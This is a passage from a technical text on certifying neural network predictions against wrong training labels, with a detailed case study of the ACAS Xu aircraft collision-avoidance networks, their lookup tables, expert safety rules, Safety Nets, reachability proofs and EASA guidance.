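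With this method, dividing the data into many parts can reduce the number of wrong labels that predictions survive. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report the number that at least half of the correct predictions survive. With one type of classifier on CIFAR-10, it fell from 219 with 10 parts to 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, it fell from 356 with 12 parts to 82 with 1,200. The advantage of using fewer parts depends on having stable classifiers, since more parts still helped with less stable ones.

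These results are exact only for networks of infinite width, so for a real network the certificate is an approximation. If the network's narrowest layer has w neurons, its difference from the kernel model is very likely to be at most a constant times ln(w)/√w. The value of ln(w)/√w is about 0.09 at w = 10,000 and 0.014 at w = 1,000,000, but calculating a safe margin also requires knowing the constant.

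The model certified on CIFAR-10 is also simpler than its name suggests. Its one hidden layer has no nonlinear function, so it can only compute a linear function of the image features it receives, which another network learned without labels. The guarantee is useful for this design, but we can infer little from it about a deep network that learns everything from the noisy labels. For networks of finite width, Mohgaonkar and colleagues combined EnsembleCert with the interval method of Sosnin and colleagues. This improved on the ordinary voting certificate, but they tried it only on linear networks and with a small number of parts.

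### Searching for labels that change the answer

When no certificate is available, a team can look for a counterexample. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (Kim, Mitchell and Wang, 2026) does this for decisions about people. Its method searches for a counterfactual dataset, which is the training set with a small number of labels changed in a way that would give a particular person a different result.

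The method ranks the training labels by the influence z_i that each would have in a linear regression and by how similar the neurons active for that training example are to those active for the person. The program flips the labels at the top of the ranking, retrains the network and checks whether the prediction changes. A condition can limit the search to labels that might be biased, such as those of people in the same protected group.

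On three small datasets, Kim and colleagues could check every possible change to a single label. Changing one label could reverse the prediction for 3 of 10 people in the first dataset, 24 of 121 in the second and 38 of 182 in the third. The search found all but four of these cases. On four larger datasets, they allowed changes to at most 0.1% of the labels and tested 200 people from each. The search found changes that reversed the predictions for 9% to 22% of them, while random changes reversed 2.5% to 7.5%.

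A reversal proves that the prediction depends on a few labels, but someone still has to check whether those labels are wrong or biased. A failed search doesn't prove that the prediction is stable, because the method tries only a tiny fraction of the possible changes. The true share of unstable predictions on the larger datasets may therefore be well above 22%.

### Stable predictions can be wrong

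A stable prediction may still be wrong, so Sosnin and colleagues distinguish predictions that are "certified stable" from those that are "certified correct", which must also match the test label. In their mortgage results, with up to 0.1% of training labels wrong, 93.9% of predictions were stable, but only 61.9% of all predictions matched the recorded decision. At least 32% of predictions were therefore stable but did not match the recorded decision.

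A model whose predictions did not depend on its training labels would pass every certificate in this section. Strong regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its data, causes a milder form of this problem in practice by making predictions more stable. Meyer and colleagues found that more regularisation increased the share of stable predictions but lowered accuracy. The small C in ScaLabelCert has a similar effect, although Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that accuracy remained competitive. A team should therefore report certified accuracy, corrected for errors in the test labels, alongside the share of stable predictions.

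Stability under label changes doesn't imply stability under input changes. Abstract Gradient Training can address both, because a verifier can treat both the weights and the inputs as intervals. A proof of local robustness then holds for every network that training could have produced. This property is demanding even with no errors in the training data. In the experiment with retinal scans, allowing each pixel to change by 0.009 pushed the guaranteed accuracy below 50% in that case.

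### Worst-case errors and random mistakes

All these certificates assume that the wrong labels are the ones that matter most for the input being tested. Random errors do much less damage. Suppose 10,000 training labels have equal influence on a prediction, with 5,200 for the predicted class and 4,800 against it. The predicted class leads by 400, so 201 wrong labels, or about 2%, are enough to reverse the prediction if they are all among the 5,200.

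If each label instead has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, most errors cancel out. Correcting them would turn about 104 labels against the prediction and 96 in its favour, leaving an average lead of 384. In general, random errors at a rate η multiply the lead by 1 − 2η on average. The standard deviation is 28, so the lead would have to fall almost 14 standard deviations below its average to reverse the prediction. A worst-case certificate fails for this prediction at an error rate of just over 2%, although random errors at that rate would practically never change it.

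Real labelling errors lie between these extremes. If annotators labelled every red car "truck", those errors might be a tiny share of the dataset, but they would be the labels that most influence the prediction for another red car. For consistent errors like these, it is reasonable to assume the worst case, and a condition φ that selects red cars keeps that assumption from being stricter than necessary.

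For scattered errors, a probabilistic claim is more informative. Meyer and colleagues suggest asking what share of the plausible datasets would change a prediction, and consider this more promising than exact answers for complicated models. A team that can state how likely each alternative label is could draw complete lists of labels at random and retrain on each. If none of 2,995 lists changed the prediction, the formula used for sampled inputs would support the claim, with 95% confidence, that at least 99.9% of plausible lists leave it unchanged. For a linear model, each retraining is one weighted sum, so this takes very little time. For a large network, a team might have enough compute for only 59 training runs, which would support a claim about at least 95% of lists. It can reuse the 59 networks for every test input, but the 95% confidence then applies to each prediction separately.

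## A complete example with an aircraft collision-avoidance network

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, it uses the position and motion of a nearby aircraft, the intruder, to issue one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. The original system looks up the advisory in large tables, which researchers have compressed into neural networks. The networks' labels come from these tables rather than from annotators, but they still don't determine what the networks should do.

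### The task and its labels

Seven quantities describe an encounter: the distance ρ and direction θ to the intruder, its heading ψ relative to the aircraft's own, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time τ until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes five tables, one for each previous advisory. Each covers nearly 90 million encounters and takes up 944 MB, too much for many small aircraft.

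The best-known replacement is a set of 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of τ. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs, has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, and outputs a score for each advisory. Together the networks need about 2.4 MB instead of 4.7 GB.

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain how to compute such a table, using simplified open-source versions of the system:

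1. Lay a grid over all possible encounters.
2. Set penalties for near collisions, for alerts and for reversing an earlier advisory.
3. For each grid point and advisory, list the encounters that could follow one second later, with their probabilities. In the simplified model, each aircraft turns at its average rate with probability 0.5 and at either extreme with probability 0.25.
4. Set all scores to zero, then update them repeatedly until they settle:

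Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

Here Q(s, a) is the score of advisory a in encounter s, and R(s, a) is the immediate reward, which is negative for a penalty. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that encounter s′ comes next, the maximum is over the advisories a′ available in s′, and γ reduces the weight of later events. This method is called dynamic programming. The label for each grid point is the advisory with the highest score.

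### How a computed label can be wrong

Running the computation again gives the same labels, so they contain no random errors. If the table defines the right answer, the label error rate at the grid points is zero. But an aircraft is almost never exactly at a grid point, and the table may not define the right answer.

The labels are coarse between grid points. In the simplified horizontal system, neighbouring grid points are 9° apart in direction and 10 to 8,000 feet apart in distance. Engineers can fill the gaps by using the nearest grid point or by interpolating the scores, and the two methods can disagree. Suppose strong left scores −10 and clear of conflict scores −12 at 1,500 feet, and they score −30 and −10 at 2,000 feet. For an intruder at 1,700 feet, the nearest grid point gives strong left. Interpolation scores strong left at −18 and clear of conflict at −11.2, so the advisory is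 clear of conflict.

The labels also depend on the penalties. When Julian and Kochenderfer reduced the penalty for alerts, the new table issued more of them, and networks trained on it stayed provably safe under looser assumptions about how the aircraft turn. The original labels were optimal for a designer who cared more about avoiding unnecessary alerts. As with the salaries, relabelling cannot determine which penalties to use.

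### Expert rules, and a table that breaks them

Engineers wrote ten rules for the networks that don't depend on the table. Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification*, give one of them in full, for an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching:

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960 ⇒ "clear of conflict" does not have the best score

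Distances are in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second. The rule forbids one advisory but allows any of the other four. It also covers very few encounters, since its two angle conditions alone exclude all but about one in 7,900 combinations of angles. Julian and Kochenderfer call such rules "only sanity checks".

Boniol and colleagues added an eleventh rule, for an intruder directly behind that is flying no faster than the aircraft:

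v_int ≤ v_own, 8500 ≤ ρ ≤ 62000, −3.1416 ≤ θ ≤ −3.1316 and −0.06 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.06 ⇒ the advisory is "clear of conflict"

This rule does choose an advisory. Its first condition compares two inputs, so a box can't express it.

The networks often break the original rules, as the 47 counterexamples from the 2026 verification competition showed. An engineer would ordinarily attribute these failures to the network and retrain it on the table.

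However, the tables also break some of the rules. Boniol and colleagues converted each table into a binary decision diagram, a compact chain of yes-or-no tests that gives exactly the same advisory at every grid point, and searched all the grid points for violations. They report that four of the ten rules fail in at least one of the five tables, and confirmed the counterexamples in the original tables. One of these rules limits the value of a score, which the diagrams don't store, so its reported failure is doubtful. The other three concern only which advisory ranks best or worst. The eleventh rule held in all five tables.

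A violation doesn't show whether the table or the rule is wrong. The engineers had checked some rules on only a few networks, and those rules may be too broad for the others. One rule, for example, holds when the previous advisory was clear of conflict but fails after weak right or strong right. Passing the check can also be weak evidence when the grid is coarse. The tables have 39 values for the intruder's direction, about 9° apart if evenly spaced, and the head-on rule covers a range of only 7°. Checking that rule on a table therefore tests at most one direction, while a proof about a network covers every direction in the range.

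Where a rule and the table conflict, no network can satisfy both. Leino and colleagues designed an extra layer that takes less than a millisecond to reorder a network's scores when they break a rule. The layer keeps the network's top-ranked advisory if the rules allow it and otherwise follows the rules, so an engineer who adds it has chosen to trust the rules over the table.

### How closely the networks match the table

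An engineer who trusts the table can instead require the network to agree with it. Boniol and colleagues tested five of the 45 networks on every grid point they covered, and counted the points where an avoidance manoeuvre is needed separately:

| Network | Agreement where the table gives "clear of conflict" | Agreement where the table requires a manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.76% | 57.44% |
| 2 | 96.58% | 69.95% |
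| 3 | 92.30% | 68.53% |
| 4 | 98.54% | 59.58% |
| 5 | 98.22% | 59.87% |

An overall average would hide this weakness. If 90% of the grid points needed no manoeuvre, the first network would agree with the table on 93.7% of all points, despite being wrong on more than 40% of the points that needed one.

These figures don't show how dangerous the disagreements are, because advising weak left instead of strong left counts the same as advising clear of conflict. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) reports that the scores of different advisories are very close at short range, so some disagreements there may matter little, but a team can't assume all of them are harmless.

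### Checking agreement box by box

Damour and colleagues turned agreement into a property that also covers the space between grid points. Neighbouring grid points form the corners of a box, and the advisories at the corners become the set of admissible labels for everything inside it:

for all x in the box: the network's advisory for x is one of the advisories at the corners

If all the corners have the same advisory, the network must give that advisory throughout the box. If some corners have weak left and others have clear of conflict, the network may give either advisory. This is the lenient property for a set of classes, applied to labels that are uncertain because the grid is coarse.

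The method has four steps:

1. Divide the input space into boxes along the grid lines, and list the advisories at each box's corners.
2. Run a fast verifier that over-approximates the network's outputs, and accept every box for which it proves the property.
3. Run slower, exact verifiers on the remaining boxes.
4. Store the table's entries for every box that still has no proof. In flight, the system checks whether the encounter lies in a stored box. If it does, the system uses the table, and otherwise it uses the network.

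This combination is called a Safety Net. An "unknown" costs memory but not safety, because the system falls back on the table there.

Damour and colleagues tried this for aircraft at the same altitude flying at fixed speeds of 438 and 414 feet per second, which left 304,000 boxes. In 87% of them, the table allowed only one advisory. The fast verifier took about 15 minutes for each design, and the exact verifiers took two to three days. The fixed speeds are the worst case "most of the time", according to the paper, so the proof doesn't extend to other speeds without further checks.

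The property does not always require the network to match the table at the grid points. Suppose three neighbouring points on a line have the advisories "clear of conflict", "weak left" and "clear of conflict". Both boxes between them then allow either advisory, so a network that always gives "clear of conflict" satisfies the property, although it contradicts the table at the middle point. A network could therefore omit a manoeuvre that the table requires only in a strip one grid point wide and still pass. A team can catch such errors by also checking the network against the table at every grid point.

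Irfan, Julian and colleagues (2020) left the uncertain regions out of their tests in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*. They studied 45 of the 50 networks for a small-drone version of the system. The full set agreed with the system's table on 94.4% of grid points. They grouped neighbouring grid points with the same advisory into boxes and tested for local robustness only inside those boxes. In a sample of about 1% of the boxes, the networks gave the right advisory throughout 97.7% of the volume on average, and the worst network did so in 67%. This test avoids unfair failures at the boundaries between advisories, but it also misses any mistakes there.

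### Checking every grid point

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, used a simpler check. They ran the networks on every grid point and stored the correct advisory wherever a network was wrong. In flight, the system first moves each encounter to the nearest grid point, so the networks never receive an untested input. Because the set of inputs is finite, testing them all is a proof, and no verifier is needed.

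They did this for the simplified systems:

| System | Networks | Grid points per network | Agreement before correction | Total memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 40 | 53,792 | 99.65% | 4.76 MiB |
| Vertical | 9 | 4,053,465 | 97.77% | 222.83 MiB |

After correction, both systems match their tables at every grid point, but between grid points the advisory depends on the rounding. Earlier versions interpolated the scores instead, so the corrected system could give a different advisory from the original in a case like the intruder at 1,700 feet.

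The memory savings are less impressive than they look. Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB needed for the full ACAS X system, but the simplified tables are much smaller. Their networks need to reproduce only the advisory, not the scores, so a plain list with one byte per grid point would hold the same information in about 2.1 MiB for the horizontal system and 34.8 MiB for the vertical one. They estimate that more compact storage would shrink the vertical Safety Net to about 20 MiB, which is smaller than the plain list, but the horizontal networks alone take up 3.22 MiB, which is larger than the list for that system.

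The decision diagrams are a strong alternative for the full horizontal tables. All five together need about 12 MB and match the tables at every grid point without a fallback. Boniol and colleagues report that the networks with a Safety Net need 65 MB or more per table. However, the diagrams lack the scores that ACAS Xu needs to avoid several aircraft at once.

### Proving that the aircraft stay apart

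Agreement with the table is only a means of avoiding collisions. To prove safety directly, an engineer has to follow the encounter through time, because each advisory changes the next input. Julian and Kochenderfer do this with over-approximations:

1. Divide the possible encounters into small cells, and mark every cell in which an encounter can begin.
2. Use a verifier to find all the advisories the network might give anywhere in each marked cell.
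3. For each of those advisories, calculate every position the aircraft could reach one second later, and mark all the cells that overlap those positions. Add any cells in which a new intruder can appear.
4. Repeat until a near collision becomes reachable or the set of reachable cells stops changing.

Take a vertical encounter with an intruder in level flight. If h is its height above the aircraft, v the aircraft's rate of climb and a its acceleration, the height difference one second later is

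h′ = h − v − a/2

Suppose a cell contains heights from 400 to 420 feet and climb rates from 0 to 5 feet per second. If the advisory is to descend, with an acceleration of −12.2, the new height difference lies between 401.1 and 426.1 feet. If the network could also advise climbing somewhere in the cell, with an acceleration of 12.2, the method adds the range from 388.9 to 413.9 feet. Because the method allows either advisory anywhere in the cell, it may include positions the real system would never reach.

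In the horizontal system, a near collision means the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart when they reach the same altitude. Irfan and colleagues applied the method to their small-drone networks and to the table that supplied the labels. They fixed the speeds at 186 and 142 feet per second and let δ be the largest deviation from the assumed turn rates.

| δ (degrees per second) | Proved separation, networks | Proved separation, table |
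|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 feet | 781 feet |
| 0.1 | 819 feet | 410 feet |
| 0.2 | 475 feet | 280 feet |

With δ = 0.1, the method proves that the networks are safe but can't prove the same of the table that supplied their labels. The table may still be safe, because its low proved separation may come from the over-approximation. The result also doesn't show that the networks are safer than the table. When Irfan and colleagues began with aircraft already at the same altitude and set δ to zero, the proved separation was slightly larger for the table. Their results show that a network can disagree with its labels on more than 5% of grid points and still be safe under the assumed motion.

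Those assumptions are narrow, because δ = 0 means that the intruder flies perfectly straight and the aircraft turns at exactly the advised rate. Julian and Kochenderfer could not prove safety for their horizontal system when both aircraft flew at the same speed, or when the measured position could be wrong by up to 5% of the distance. With that sensor error, the networks could keep alternating between strong left and strong right advisories.

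A similar problem appeared in the vertical system when the pilot took up to three seconds to respond. The network kept reversing its advice, and near collisions became reachable. Adding a rule against repeated reversals made the proof succeed again. The box-by-box check would miss this fault because each reversal may be admissible for its own box.

### What an operator could claim

| Proof | Claim | What remains open |
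|---|---|---|
| Expert rule | In the encounters the rule covers, the network never gives the forbidden advice | All other encounters |
| Box-by-box agreement, with fallback | At the speeds checked, every advisory matches the table at some corner of the surrounding box | Whether the table is right, and whether successive advisories fit together |
| Agreement at every grid point, with fallback | Every advisory is the one the table gives at the nearest grid point | Whether that advisory suits the actual encounter |
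| Safety of the whole flight | At the stated speeds and turn rates, the aircraft stay at least 1,000 feet apart when they reach the same altitude | Other speeds, less precise turns, delays and sensor errors |

An operator whose regulator accepts the table as the standard would mainly need the network to agree with it. An operator who doubts the table needs the proof about the whole flight, which doesn't use the labels. The two guarantees can't simply be combined. If a Safety Net were added to Irfan and colleagues' networks, the proof of 1,000 feet would no longer apply, because the fallback would replace some of the networks' advisories with the table's. The team would have to repeat the analysis for the combined system.

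### What European guidance asks about labels

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still developing its rules for machine learning. It published the second issue of its guidance in March 2024 and proposed detailed specifications in November 2025. In June 2026 it released a draft third issue of the guidance, open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists "controls for data collection, selection, labelling, quality and representativeness" among the evidence it expects. It suggests that authorities ask applicants how they selected, labelled and protected their datasets, and whether the data are representative. The paper contains no maximum label error rate. EASA asks for evidence proportionate to the safety risk and to how much people rely on the system.

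Christensen and colleagues argue that a Safety Net meets several objectives in the 2024 guidance by design. One is to bound how much worse a network performs on new inputs than on its training data, and another is to verify the network against the requirements. Checking every grid point leaves no untested inputs and no uncorrected disagreements with the table, so the argument is sound if the table is the requirement and rounding to the nearest grid point is acceptable.

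The quality of the labels is still unresolved. An applicant can answer the question about representativeness by pointing out that the grid covers the whole operating range, and the question about labelling by documenting how the table was computed. Neither answer justifies making the table the requirement when it breaks at least three of the experts' rules. Damour and colleagues add flight simulations to their own case for certification because conformity with a standard table may not be enough. An applicant should also list every known conflict between the table and the rules, and state which one the aircraft will follow in each case.
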